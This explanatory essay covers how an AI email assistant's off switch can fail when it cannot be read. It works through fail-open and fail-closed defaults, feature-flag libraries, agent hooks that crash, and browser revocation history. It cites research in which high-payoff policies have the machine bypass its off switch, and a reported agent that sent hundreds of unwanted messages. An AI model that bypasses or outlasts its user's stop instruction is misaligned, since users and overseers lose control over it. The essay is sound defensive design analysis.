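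The assistant doesn't always ask more when the user knows more. In a variant with three versions, a user who knows her exact version does better with an assistant that asks about one of the two types of code than with one that asks about both. But if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely decide alone. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, the user can safely decide alone, so always asking is again among the best policies.

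Mira knows whether she wants mail to go out, but she may not know what the assistant's reply says or how soon the client needs it. If the notification asking "Send reply?" includes the draft and the deadline, she has nearly all the information she needs to decide. However, the fault that keeps the assistant from reading the switch may also keep the notification from reaching her.

Garber and colleagues look for the policies with the highest average payoff, and some of those policies have the machine bypass its off switch. They warn designers to weigh that payoff against keeping machines willing to defer. A designer could reasonably accept a lower average payoff from an assistant that always asks. Garber and colleagues also still assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking.

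#### When asking has a cost

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game to many rounds and penalizes asking and overseeing. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, while the human chooses to trust it or check its work. If the agent asks and the human trusts it, the action goes ahead unchecked. Overman and Bayati trained two language models to play the agent and the human in simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and to check mainly at the risky steps, and safety violations fell. Because a model played the human, the experiment doesn't show that tired or busy people would learn to do the same.

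*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyzes a case where the agent asks about good and bad proposals alike, so the question doesn't help the human tell them apart. She either approves everything, which wastes her time, or blocks the good proposals along with the bad. Meta's executives worried about the first outcome, in which users approve by reflex.

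### What a wrong send costs

Reports of real incidents give some idea of C. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* reported on Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who had been using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and unwanted messages to random contacts. A fuller version of the story, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, includes a reply from OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who called the tool unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks.

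The story doesn't mention Boyd turning the agent off, so these may not be wrong sends in the strict sense, but they do give a sense of scale. At six messages a minute, Mira's assistant would send 500 in less than an hour and a half. The harm also depended on who received the messages. Those to Boyd and his wife were mostly a nuisance, while a stranger or a business contact might have held them against him.

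The law sometimes sets a dollar amount for a wrong send. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts automated and unwanted calls, and courts have often applied it to texts. Its clause on automated calls, as reproduced by the call-centre software maker Convoso, lets a recipient claim $500 per violation or the actual monetary loss, whichever is greater. Section 305.053 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code allows a similar claim, and the court can raise the $500 to $1,500 if the sender broke the law knowingly or intentionally.

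A Texas case shows how such claims add up. According to Manatt's *One Call, One Damage Award, Holds Texas Federal Court*, Steve Noviello received ten texts and three calls although his number was on the national do-not-call list. Four more texts followed after he told the sender to stop. The jury awarded him $8,500, which the judge cut to $6,500, or $500 for each of 13 calls and texts. The judge also declined to triple the award because, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treble Trouble in Paradise* (2023), Noviello hadn't proved that the person who promised to stop had sent the later texts. Whoever sent them may not have known about his request, like the gateways that never received a revocation.

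At $500 each, 500 unlawful texts would cost $250,000. If withholding a marketing text costs a business $25 on average, a $500 penalty makes C 20 times B.

However, this law would cover few of Mira's messages. It protects recipients who don't want to hear from a sender, not a user whose own assistant ignored her, and Mira's client may welcome a reply she didn't want to send. The law also applies to calls and texts, while her assistant writes emails. Mondaq's *Reminder That Statutory Damages for a DNC Violation Should Not Start at $500 Per Call or Text* adds that some violations give recipients no right to sue and that $500 isn't an automatic starting point in do-not-call cases.

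Even its use against texts is in doubt. Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action Under 227(c)* (2026) reports that two federal judges in Georgia rejected do-not-call claims in February 2026 because they ruled that a text isn't a "telephone call". A magistrate judge in Florida recommended the same result and also recommended dismissing a claim under the rules on automated equipment. One of the Georgia cases is on appeal. If a business set C at $500 per text, the true figure could therefore depend on where it gets sued.

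### Both errors in one alert system

Los Angeles County made errors of both kinds within two days during the January 2025 wildfires, which killed 31 people. Its emergency office sends evacuation alerts to mobile phones when the commanders fighting a fire request them. The officials were uncertain about where the fires were rather than about a switch, but they faced the same choice between sending, withholding and waiting for better information.

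The Eaton fire began on the evening of January 7 and at first spread east. The following times for the area west of Lake Avenue in Altadena come from Los Angeles County's synopsis of a review by the consultants McChrystal Group. Callers reported fire there from 10:50 p.m., though damage inspectors later listed none of the addresses they gave. The first confirmed building fire was at 12:55 a.m. At 2:18 a.m., firefighters radioed that the fire appeared to be moving west, and alerts went out at 3:25 a.m. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds 'no failure' by officials*.

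Investigators disagree about whether those alerts were late. Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Citygate, a consultancy the department hired. The study concluded that commanders had not delayed. High winds had grounded the aircraft that would have tracked the fire, and the main front didn't cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m.

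Two later state-level inquiries were more critical. The Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026) covers an investigation for California's governor, which found that paramedics' reports of a storm of embers in west Altadena never reached commanders, who took over an hour to order evacuations after they learned of fire there. The paper's *More failures found in L.A.'s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026) reports the state auditor's December 2026 finding that nine zones received no alert until the fire was within half a mile or already burning inside them. In one case, firefighters spent more than 40 minutes confirming the fire's location. Canyon News' *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late* (2026) reports that the county disputed several of the audit's findings.

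The disagreement is partly about what counts as the fire's arrival. The alerts came before the main front, but the county acknowledges in its synopsis that smaller fires had reached west Altadena in the early morning. An alert ahead of the main front was little help to someone whose street was already burning. The 40 minutes spent on confirmation were a deferral, and L rose throughout.

The opposite error came on January 9, when officials drew a small target area around the new Kenneth fire but the alert went to the whole county, nearly 10 million people. The Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) explains that the software failed to upload the target area and didn't warn anyone that it was missing. The head of the software company, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), said the system had defaulted to sending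 county-wide, so it treated a missing target area as permission to alert everyone.

Staff cancelled the alert in 2 minutes 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that phone network equipment had stored the alerts and sent them when its power returned. Garcia's office later blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers instead. On either explanation, a sender can't assume that a quick cancellation will limit the harm from a wrong send.

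For an evacuation order, B is usually far larger than C. If a missed warning is 100 times as bad as a false one, officials should send the order once the probability that it is needed reaches 1%. But C should also include the effect of false alarms on later warnings. Members of Congress (2025) wrote to the software company that mistaken and repeated alerts can cause fatigue and erode public trust. Each person who learns to ignore alerts makes the next real one less useful.

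The McChrystal review left out the mistaken alert. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* quotes a county official explaining that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. To judge the balance, an organisation needs to study both its late messages and its mistaken ones. If it studies only the late ones, it is likely to conclude that it should send sooner, and if it studies only the mistaken ones, it is likely to add more checks.

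Missing alerts, like Mira's withheld replies, are harder to notice than mistaken ones. The auditor found that one zone in Altadena never received an evacuation alert, which the county blamed on a system problem. According to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*, the auditor wants the state to check through a second source that local agencies have sent their alerts.

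### Where the numbers would come from

The company behind Mira's assistant can estimate r from its record of switch changes, but one user's record is short. Suppose Mira turned the assistant off three times last month, which suggests a rate of once every ten days. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about once every 48 days to once every 3.5 days. The trust period for a routine reply could then be anywhere from 4 to 57 hours. Pooling many users' records narrows the range but hides differences between users.

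The rate isn't constant either. Mira turns the assistant off when a negotiation becomes delicate, or perhaps just after it has sent something foolish. At those times p falls much faster than exp(−rt), so an assistant that relies on her average rate will overestimate p when a wrong send would do the most harm.

To estimate how much a failed lookup reveals, the company can wait until each outage ends and check which users had the switch off. It would need records of many users, because most will have had the switch on. It can also use these records to see how long outages last, which helps to estimate L. Small errors in p still matter a lot. If p is 0.999 instead of 0.99, the largest delay cost at which deferring beats sending falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

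B and C are harder to estimate, because few people could put a number on how bad a wrong send is. Some would also object to weighing them at all, arguing that Mira's "off" is an instruction and a client's inconvenience shouldn't count against it. This objection has some merit and is a reason to set C high, but it can't justify requiring certainty. Even after a successful lookup the reading is a fraction of a second old, so p is never quite 1, and an assistant that required certainty would never send anything.

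Mira could more easily say how long the assistant may keep sending when it can't reach the switch. If she says an hour, and she turns the assistant off about every ten days, she is treating a wrong send as about 240 times as bad as a wrong silence. She may want to set different limits for client replies and appointment reminders.

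## The four possible defaults, and which ones software libraries use

A programmer has to write Mira's rule for how long the assistant may keep sending without a fresh reading into its code. Each of the four defaults takes only a few lines. In the sketches below, a lookup returns "on", "off" or, if anything goes wrong, "unreadable".

```
reading = look up the switch

FAIL CLOSED
  if reading is "on":           send the reply
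  otherwise:                    drop it

FAIL OPEN
  if reading is "off":          drop the reply
  otherwise:                    send it

HOLD THE LAST VALUE
  if reading is "unreadable":   reading = last_reading
  otherwise:                    last_reading = reading
  if reading is "on":           send the reply
  otherwise:                    drop it

DEFER
  if reading is "on":           send the reply
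  if reading is "off":          drop it
  if reading is "unreadable":   queue it and look again later
```

### Two minutes, two days and a restart

Suppose the assistant sends 300 replies on an ordinary day and six a minute at its busiest. A two-minute outage at the busiest time then affects 12 replies, and a two-day outage affects 600. In a third case, the assistant restarts during an outage and has no saved reading of the switch. The table shows the outcome if Mira kept the assistant on throughout, and if she turned it off just after its last successful reading.

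| Default | Mira's switch | Two-minute outage | Two-day outage | Restart, no saved reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | On | 12 replies dropped | 600 replies dropped | Replies dropped until a lookup succeeds |
| Fail closed | Off | Nothing sent | Nothing sent | Nothing sent |
| Fail open | On | Normal service | Normal service | Normal service |
| Fail open | Off | 12 wrong sends | 600 wrong sends | Every reply is a wrong send |
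| Hold the last value | On | Normal service | Normal service | No value to hold |
| Hold the last value | Off | 12 wrong sends | 600 wrong sends | No value to hold |
| Defer | On | 12 replies up to two minutes late | 600 replies up to two days late | Replies late |
| Defer | Off | Nothing sent | Nothing sent | Nothing sent |

At Mira's usual rate, the chance that she turns the assistant off in any given two minutes is about 1 in 7,200. Holding the last value will almost always be right for that long, and deferring does little harm. Over two days, an assistant that keeps sending has about an 18% chance of writing to people after she told it to stop. Deferring also causes problems over two days, because many of the queued replies are no longer worth sending, and at six a minute the rest could take up to 100 minutes to go out.

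In the code for holding the last value, `last_reading` is empty after a restart. An empty value isn't "on", so the final line drops the reply and the program fails closed. If the last two lines were instead "if reading is 'off', drop the reply; otherwise, send it", the program would behave the same whenever it had a reading to hold, but it would fail open after a restart. A restart also turns deferred replies into dropped ones if the queue is kept only in memory, because the queue is lost when the program stops.

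### What feature-flag libraries do

A feature flag is a value on a remote server that turns part of a program on or off. Companies use flags to release new features gradually and to disable broken ones. Mira's setting works similarly, so a developer might well store it as a flag and use an existing library to read it.

The libraries from LaunchDarkly, ConfigCat and Unleash keep the last value they received while a program runs. If they have no value, they return a fallback that the programmer wrote into the code.

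LaunchDarkly describes both behaviours in its advice on outages. Copies of a program that are already connected keep using the flag data in memory. New copies use the fallback while they keep trying to connect. LaunchDarkly also tells customers not to make their programs wait for a connection before starting, so a new copy may begin work with only the fallback.

ConfigCat's library checks for changes every 60 seconds by default. Szoke's *How ConfigCat SDKs Keep Applications Running During Outages* describes an outage in which a program downloads its settings at 10:00 and loses its connection at 10:01. At 10:04 someone raises the share of users who see a new feature from 10% to 25%. The program keeps using 10% until the connection returns at 10:07 and the next check succeeds. That delay would matter little for a new feature, but if the change at 10:04 had been Mira turning her assistant off,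 the assistant would have sent at least 18 more replies at its busiest rate.

Unleash's library for the programming language Go also saves the flag data to disk. According to Unleash's *Go SDK*, the library loads the saved file when the program starts, before it asks the server for new data, so an assistant that uses it can keep the last value through a restart. By default, the library saves the file in the machine's temporary directory, so a program that restarts on a new cloud machine may not find it. If the library has no data, it returns false unless the programmer has supplied a different fallback.

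The Go library also has a function that makes a program wait for its first successful download. If the server is unreachable, the program waits indefinitely, even when the library has already loaded a saved file. An assistant that called this function at start-up would send nothing during an outage, whatever fallback its programmer had chosen.

### Why a restart can change the answer

Two copies of the same assistant can therefore treat Mira differently in the same outage. If the library keeps flag data only in memory, a copy that has been running since the morning uses the last value it read, while a copy that has just restarted has no earlier value and uses the fallback.

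| Last reading before the outage | Fallback in the code | Running copy | Restarted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Do not send | Sends | Silent |
| On | Send | Sends | Sends |
| Off | Do not send | Silent | Silent |
| Off | Send | Silent | Sends |

The last row is the worst because the assistant had stopped when Mira turned it off, but a restart during the outage made it start writing again. Restarting a program is among the first things engineers try when something is wrong, so restarts and outages tend to happen together.

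Some programs restart all the time, such as the serverless functions Szoke mentions, which a cloud provider starts for a single task and then shuts down. If Mira's assistant started afresh for each incoming email, it would never have an earlier reading in memory, so the fallback would determine every reply for the whole outage.

LaunchDarkly and ConfigCat both offer storage outside the program's memory as a remedy. LaunchDarkly also supplies a relay, an intermediary that a customer runs near its own programs. But a relay that starts during the outage has no data to pass on unless it has its own store.

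The program must also save the time it read the switch, or an "on" from two days ago will look new after a restart. Unleash's list of settings for its Go library has none for rejecting a saved file that is too old, so a developer who wanted an age limit would have to add one.

### How an unreadable switch can look like an ordinary answer

OpenFeature is a vendor-neutral specification for feature-flag libraries. Its *Flag Evaluation API* requires that a lookup never crash the program that makes it, and that it return the programmer's default value if something goes wrong. The specification also advises against writing log messages during lookups, because a missing flag could fill the logs with thousands of copies of the same message.

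These rules make sense for a shopping site, but for Mira they mean that a simple lookup returns only true or false, even when the library couldn't read her switch. An assistant that requests only the value can't apply a policy for unreadable switches, because it can't tell when the switch is unreadable.

OpenFeature lets a program listen for changes in the status of its provider, the part of the library that talks to a vendor's service. According to OpenFeature's *Events*, a provider can signal an error when it cannot evaluate flags, perhaps because it has lost its connection, and can signal that it is stale when its saved values may be out of date.

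Neither signal changes the answer by itself. In OpenFeature's *Appendix A*, the library skips the lookup and returns the default only when the provider's status is "not ready" or "fatal" (an error the provider can't recover from). The other statuses, including "stale" and "error", are "informational". A provider that has reported its data as stale can therefore keep returning "on", and the assistant will keep sending messages unless its programmer wrote code to act on the signal.

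A more detailed lookup also returns the reason for the value. OpenFeature's *Provider* recommends reasons such as "cached", "stale", "default" and "error", though it doesn't require them. Mira's assistant should use this lookup. It can treat the switch as unreadable when the reason is "error", and check the reading's age when the reason is "stale". The reason doesn't include the age, but the specification lets a provider attach extra data to each value, which could include the time of the reading.

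### Conflicting advice on kill switches

Vendors use "kill switch" to mean a flag whose only purpose is to turn off something that is causing trouble. They often recommend leaving the feature running when the switch cannot be read. Casalboni (2026), in *What is the difference between a dark launch and a kill switch?*, writes for Unleash that the fallback should mean "everything is normal" and not "kill everything". LaunchDarkly's *Choosing Fallback Values* advises failing closed for new or partly released features, and failing open for stable ones and for operational flags that are normally on.

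The argument is that a fault in the flag service shouldn't disable working features. Unleash even argues that a company would be better off with no safety switch than with one that can bring down the program.

Security guidance, by contrast, tends to treat failing open as a weakness. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, added a category called Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions in 2025. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) explains that the category applies to programs that don't prevent unusual situations, don't notice them or respond badly to them. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* lists failing open among the 24 kinds of weakness in the category.

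#### The vendors' argument applied to Mira

The vendors are right that the normal state deserves some weight. Mira has her assistant on most of the time, so stopping it for every two-minute fault would hold back many replies to prevent a very rare wrong send.

Their argument weakens when the same problem makes the switch unreadable and leads users to turn it off. Casalboni (2026), in *How should I implement a kill switch for a critical production feature?*, notes that people use kill switches during incidents, when other parts of a system are also unreliable. He concludes that the program should keep its flag data locally. But the same observation is a reason to doubt an old "on". Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant write nonsense to clients and also overloads the server that holds the switches. Thousands of users will try to turn the assistant off just as their switches become unreadable.

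The harm also lasts longer. A panel of product recommendations that stays on a web page ten minutes too long disappears once the change gets through, but an email stays in the client's inbox. And an engineer who uses a kill switch will usually watch to see whether the feature stops, while Mira may tap "off" and walk into a meeting.

An agent that stops sending doesn't have to lose its messages, either. For features that write or send data, Casalboni suggests queuing requests while the feature is off, provided they can wait. He is describing a feature that someone has deliberately turned off, but a queue works just as well when the switch can't be read. This suits most email, which can wait two minutes, but not a text telling someone that their taxi is outside.

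Unleash gives different advice about agents. It recommends that an agent lose its ability to act if a check on its authority fails. Mira's assistant is both an agent and a feature that its users normally want on, so a developer could follow Unleash's advice on kill switches and build an assistant that keeps sending, or follow its advice on agents and build one that stops.

A missing flag can also mean different things in different products. GitLab, a developer software company, says outside programs that use its flags should treat a feature as enabled once its release is final. GitLab later deletes such flags, so a missing one usually means that the feature is permanent. But if Mira's setting is missing, she may have deleted her account.

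#### The security argument applied to Mira

A check that fails open gives an attacker a reason to break it. Someone who had tricked Mira's assistant into a profitable correspondence would gain by preventing it from reading her "off" setting. A check that fails closed lets anyone who can block the lookup stop the assistant from sending her messages. For someone using a personal assistant, being impersonated by their own software is probably worse than being silenced for an hour, but for a clinic the silence might be worse.

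NIST's control on failing in a known state, SC-24, requires an organisation to choose that state and to name the failures it is planning for and the information the system should preserve. The control's guidance, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, adds that preserved information makes restarting easier, which is a good reason to save Mira's last reading. The control doesn't settle which default to use, because its guidance counts a loss of availability as a harm alongside losses of confidentiality and integrity.

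A fallback that a programmer typed only because the function required one would not meet that standard. Szoke warns ConfigCat's customers about the same habit, writing that the default value is "not just a required SDK argument".

Security rules are firmer about start-up. A collection at ATO Pathways includes one requiring a router to stop forwarding traffic if its initialisation fails, and another requiring a database to enter a secure state. The figures for Mira also support being stricter at start-up. A restarted assistant with no saved reading knows only that she has the switch on about 91% of the time. It should queue a routine reply, because sending one requires a 95.2% probability that the switch is on. A running assistant with a reading 30 seconds old has much better evidence and can reasonably keep sending for a while.

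### The naming trap

Many libraries answer false when they have no data. Whether that stops an agent depends on the name of the flag:

```
if flag("assistant_enabled") is true:     send the reply
if flag("assistant_stopped") is false:    send the reply
```

With either line, the assistant obeys Mira as long as the library can read the flag. If the flag is missing and the library returns false, an assistant that checks "enabled" stops, but one that checks "stopped" keeps sending. So a programmer who renames the flag for readability can make the assistant fail open instead of closed, without changing the fallback or breaking any test that uses a working server.

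Vendors don't agree on the names. Casalboni recommends calling a kill switch something like "disable-recommendations" and setting its default to false, so that the feature stops only when a person acts. The template in LaunchDarkly's *Kill switch flags* uses the opposite convention, in which true means "Enabled" and false means "Disabled". Each convention is consistent, but combining one vendor's names with another's fallback is dangerous, and this could easily happen when a company changes supplier or a developer copies an example.

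A malformed value has the same effect. OpenFeature recommends that a library return the programmer's default if a value has the wrong type. Suppose Mira turns the assistant off and a bug stores her "stopped" setting as the word "true" instead of the logical value true. The library finds text instead of a logical value and returns the default of false, so the assistant keeps sending, even though a person could have read her setting correctly.

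The fallback can take effect when nothing is broken. According to LaunchDarkly's *Turning flags on and off*, a flag with no explicit "off" value returns the fallback when someone turns it off. This doesn't normally happen with yes-or-no flags, because LaunchDarkly sets their "off" value to false by default. But if an "enabled" flag had no "off" value and a fallback of true, turning it off would leave the assistant running.

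For an agent that sends messages, it is safer to name the flag after the permission, such as "may_send", and the code should require an explicit yes. Missing data then means no permission is on record, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. If a company must keep a "stopped" flag, it should set the fallback to true and explain why in a comment.

### Treating an old "off" differently from an old "on"

The defaults so far treat both readings alike. An asymmetric rule keeps obeying an old "off" for as long as the outage lasts, but trusts an old "on" only up to an age limit:

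```
if reading is "unreadable":
  if last_reading is "off":                       do not send
  if last_reading is "on" and age is under limit: send the reply
  otherwise:                                      queue it
```

The limit can come from the trust-period formula or from Mira. If she chooses an hour, the assistant keeps sending throughout the two-minute outage. In the two-day outage, it sends for at most an hour, which means up to 360 replies at its busiest, and then queues the rest. The chance that Mira turns it off during that hour is about 1 in 240. After a restart, the assistant applies the same rule to a saved reading of the switch, and queues replies if it has no saved reading.

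Some access-control software already puts a time limit on saved answers. Ping Identity's *Java Agents* describes a component that guards web applications and uses a central server to check who may access them. If the server becomes unavailable, the component by default uses saved answers until they expire, then refuses requests with an error. Customers can choose instead to keep the saved answers indefinitely, so that an old permission never expires, much like an "on" in a feature-flag library.

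A developer can't usually build the age limit into a flag's fallback, because the library uses the fallback only when it can't resolve the flag. If the library still has an old "on" stored, it returns that, so the assistant's own code has to check the value's age. The fallback can vary with the request, though. Unleash's Go library accepts a function as the fallback, and LaunchDarkly shows how to choose a fallback based on the request, so the assistant could use one answer for appointment reminders and another for negotiations.

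A serious objection to the other half of the rule is that an old "off" can silence an assistant its user has turned back on. Suppose Mira turns the assistant off at nine on Monday morning, and it reads the change. At ten it loses its connection to the server, but her phone stays connected. On Tuesday at ten she turns the assistant back on, and her phone shows "on". If engineers restore the connection on Wednesday at ten, the assistant will have been silent for a full day while she believed it was answering her mail.

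This could happen often in a long outage. If Mira leaves the assistant off for a day on average, an "off" reading that is two days old has about an 81% chance of being wrong. The assistant still shouldn't send a routine reply, because that requires a 95.2% probability that the switch is on, and without a new reading the probability never rises above 91%. An appointment reminder requires only 16.7%, so by this calculation the assistant should start sending reminders about four and a half hours after it read "off".

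Few users would accept that. Mira gave an instruction, and the assistant would be overruling it because people like her usually change their minds within a day. She may also have turned it off because of a problem with the reminders, and then her usual habits would be a poor guide. The argument for obeying an old "off" is that it was an instruction, while the belief that she has since changed her mind is a guess. The day of silence is still an error, and a clinic that can't tolerate one needs another way to deliver its reminders or a second way for staff to confirm that the assistant is on.

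### When the check itself crashes

These rules work only if the code applying them runs to the end. Agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) often let a developer run a check before each tool call, such as the call that sends an email. If the check crashes, the framework has to either cancel the call or let it go ahead.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) includes a table comparing the controls in seven agent frameworks and protocols, based on official documentation and released software. One of the frameworks, CrewAI, lets developers attach a function called a hook that runs before a tool call. The table's entry for version 1.15.28 reads, in part, "other hook errors fail open", which means a tool call can still proceed after a hook crashes.

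Suppose Mira's assistant uses such a hook to read her switch. The programmer has chosen "do not send" as the fallback and set a one-hour age limit on readings. One day the server returns a timestamp in an unexpected format, and the hook crashes while calculating the reading's age. CrewAI fails open when a hook crashes, so it makes the call anyway and the email goes out, even though the flag library was set to fail closed.

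The hook's author can prevent this by catching every error inside the hook and turning it into a refusal:

```
before each send:
  try:             allowed = the switch rule permits this reply
  if that crashes: allowed = no
```

The hook also needs a time limit, because a check that hangs never produces an error to catch. Alternatively, the check can go inside the function that sends the email, before the line that sends it. In most programming languages, an uncaught error in the check then ends the function before it reaches that line.

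The table lists checks in most of the other frameworks but doesn't show what happens when a check crashes. LangGraph can pause before a chosen step. AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, both from Microsoft, let a developer's code drop a message before delivery. OpenAI's Agents SDK can ask for approval and can check a tool's inputs, but the input check covers only one type of tool, so it would miss email sent through another type. Someone building an assistant on any of these can find out what a crash does by adding a deliberate error to the check and trying to send an email to a test account.

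## What happened where systems failed open or failed closed

Web browsers had a version of Mira's problem long before AI agents did. A browser sometimes can't check whether a website's credentials are still valid. Browser makers chose to fail open, accepting the credentials when they couldn't check, and have spent more than a decade replacing that design.

### Why a failed certificate check protected nobody

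When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the site. The site keeps a matching private key secret. If someone steals the private key, they can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the owner asks the authority to revoke the certificate early.

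For years, browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate had been revoked. The browser queried the certificate authority and received a signed response, usually valid for a few days. If the response was "revoked", the browser refused to connect. If no response came, most browsers connected anyway, as *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes. Browser engineers call this "soft-fail" and call failing closed "hard-fail".

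Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, argued on his blog that the revocation check was worthless. To use a stolen key, an attacker must intercept the victim's connection to the site, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. The browser's request to the certificate authority goes through the same hotspot, so the attacker can block it. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even if the lookup succeeds on 99% of ordinary connections, it catches no stolen certificates if attackers always block it.

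Langley also considered other kinds of attacker in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). A government that controls a country's cables can block the lookup just as a fake hotspot can. Someone who hijacks a site's address record receives the site's traffic but can't intercept the browser's lookups to the certificate authority. This attacker can instead use stapling, which lets a site send the authority's signed answer with its certificate so that the browser doesn't have to look it up. The attacker saves a "good" answer from before the revocation and presents it until it expires, deliberately giving the browser a stale reading. The hijacker may not even need the stolen key, because authorities often confirm ownership by checking the site, which the hijacker now controls, and will issue a new certificate.

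Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents, where a revocation check that fails open still has some value. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without being able to intercept their traffic. To get past the check, the attacker would also have to block the victim's lookups, which is much harder than sending an email.

### Why browsers did not fail closed

The obvious remedy, known as hard-fail, was to refuse the connection whenever the authority didn't answer. This would have stopped people from logging in to many Wi-Fi hotspots, such as those in hotels, which send new users to a secure login page and block everything else, including the authority's server. Authorities' servers also had outages. APNIC's *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019) describes a study in which 36.8% of the servers that answered OCSP requests had at least one. Under hard-fail,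 according to Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage". Langley also expected that attackers would flood the authorities' servers with traffic, since knocking out one would take down many websites, and he doubted that the authorities could afford the defence.

Individual sites could choose to fail closed. An option called Must-Staple added a marker to the certificate that required the browser to refuse the connection unless the site supplied a fresh answer from the authority. APNIC's *Overcoming the limitations of OCSP* (2019) explains that the option dealt with attackers who blocked the lookup or stripped out the stapled answer. But it also meant that an outage at the authority's server could take the site down, and the study found that neither of two well-known web server programs fully supported the option. Helme, in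 *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, recalls that site owners were reluctant to let their availability depend on a server they didn't control.

Helme also mentions the trouble that OCSP caused for Mac users in November 2020, when an overloaded Apple server answered slowly and Macs checking developers' certificates took a long time to open programs. A Mac with no internet connection opened the same programs at once. Apple's check failed open when it couldn't reach the server, but a slow server left it waiting. A design that fails open also needs a short time limit, or it will behave for a while as if it failed closed.

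### Pushed lists and shorter certificates

In 2012, Chrome stopped checking revocation online in most cases. Instead, Google collected important revocations into a list and sent it to every copy of the browser through the update system. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to do so continuously from the moment of the revocation, whereas an OCSP lookup only has to be blocked for the few seconds of the attack. The list also avoided the delay of a successful OCSP check, which Langley put at a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

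According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, recent versions of Chrome's list contained only about 35,000 of the four million revocations in force, or roughly 1%. Mozilla wanted its Firefox browser to cover all of them, but the authorities' full lists add up to 300 megabytes, far too much for every user to download each day. Mozilla's system, also called CRLite, compresses the same information into a file of about four megabytes every 45 days, with small updates in between, for an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox refreshes its copy every 12 hours and checks it on the user's machine, so lookups can't time out and the authorities don't learn which sites the user visits.

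A company that replaces one way of reading a switch with another can leave some users with neither for a time. This may have happened when Mozilla moved Firefox from OCSP to CRLite for checking whether certificates had been revoked. Mozilla turned CRLite on for desktop users from Firefox 137 and announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for ordinary certificates. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a user reported that current versions of Firefox on desktop and Android were accepting revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, because its new certificates no longer supported OCSP. An Android release note appeared on the tracker later.

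Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because the certificate authority could see from each request which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates.

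Let's Encrypt also began to issue certificates that expire so soon that revoking them hardly matters. They last 160 hours instead of the usual 90 days, which cuts the longest period of misuse by a factor of 13.5. Aas (2025), in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, said they would contain no address for checking revocation. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced that anyone could now request one, but Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. A site that renews by hand, or whose automatic renewal breaks for a week, would go offline. The default lifetime will fall to 45 days over the next few years. Certificates for numeric internet addresses must be short-lived, because those addresses change hands more often than names do.

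Neither remedy would suit Mira without adjustment. Her assistant sends 300 replies on an ordinary day, so it could send up to 150 after she turned it off if it updated every 12 hours, as Firefox does, or up to 2,000 if its permission lasted as long as a short certificate. A browser can also safely keep an old revocation on its list because a revoked certificate normally stays revoked, but Mira expects to turn her assistant back on.

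### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's outage began in Service Control, a program that nobody had designed to fail closed. It checks whether the caller behind each request to Google's cloud has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. Service Control reads these rules from a database in its own region. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

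On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the check region by region, but no existing policy triggered the new code, so the rollout never tested it. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields. The database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blanks, had no code to handle them and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. Requests needed Service Control's approval, so Google's services returned errors.

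Google had an off switch, a "red button" for the faulty part of the program. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google said it should have made each copy wait a random time before trying again, with longer waits after each failed attempt. The makers of Mira's assistant would need the same precaution, or thousands of assistants could retry at once and bring down the server that holds their switches just as it recovers.

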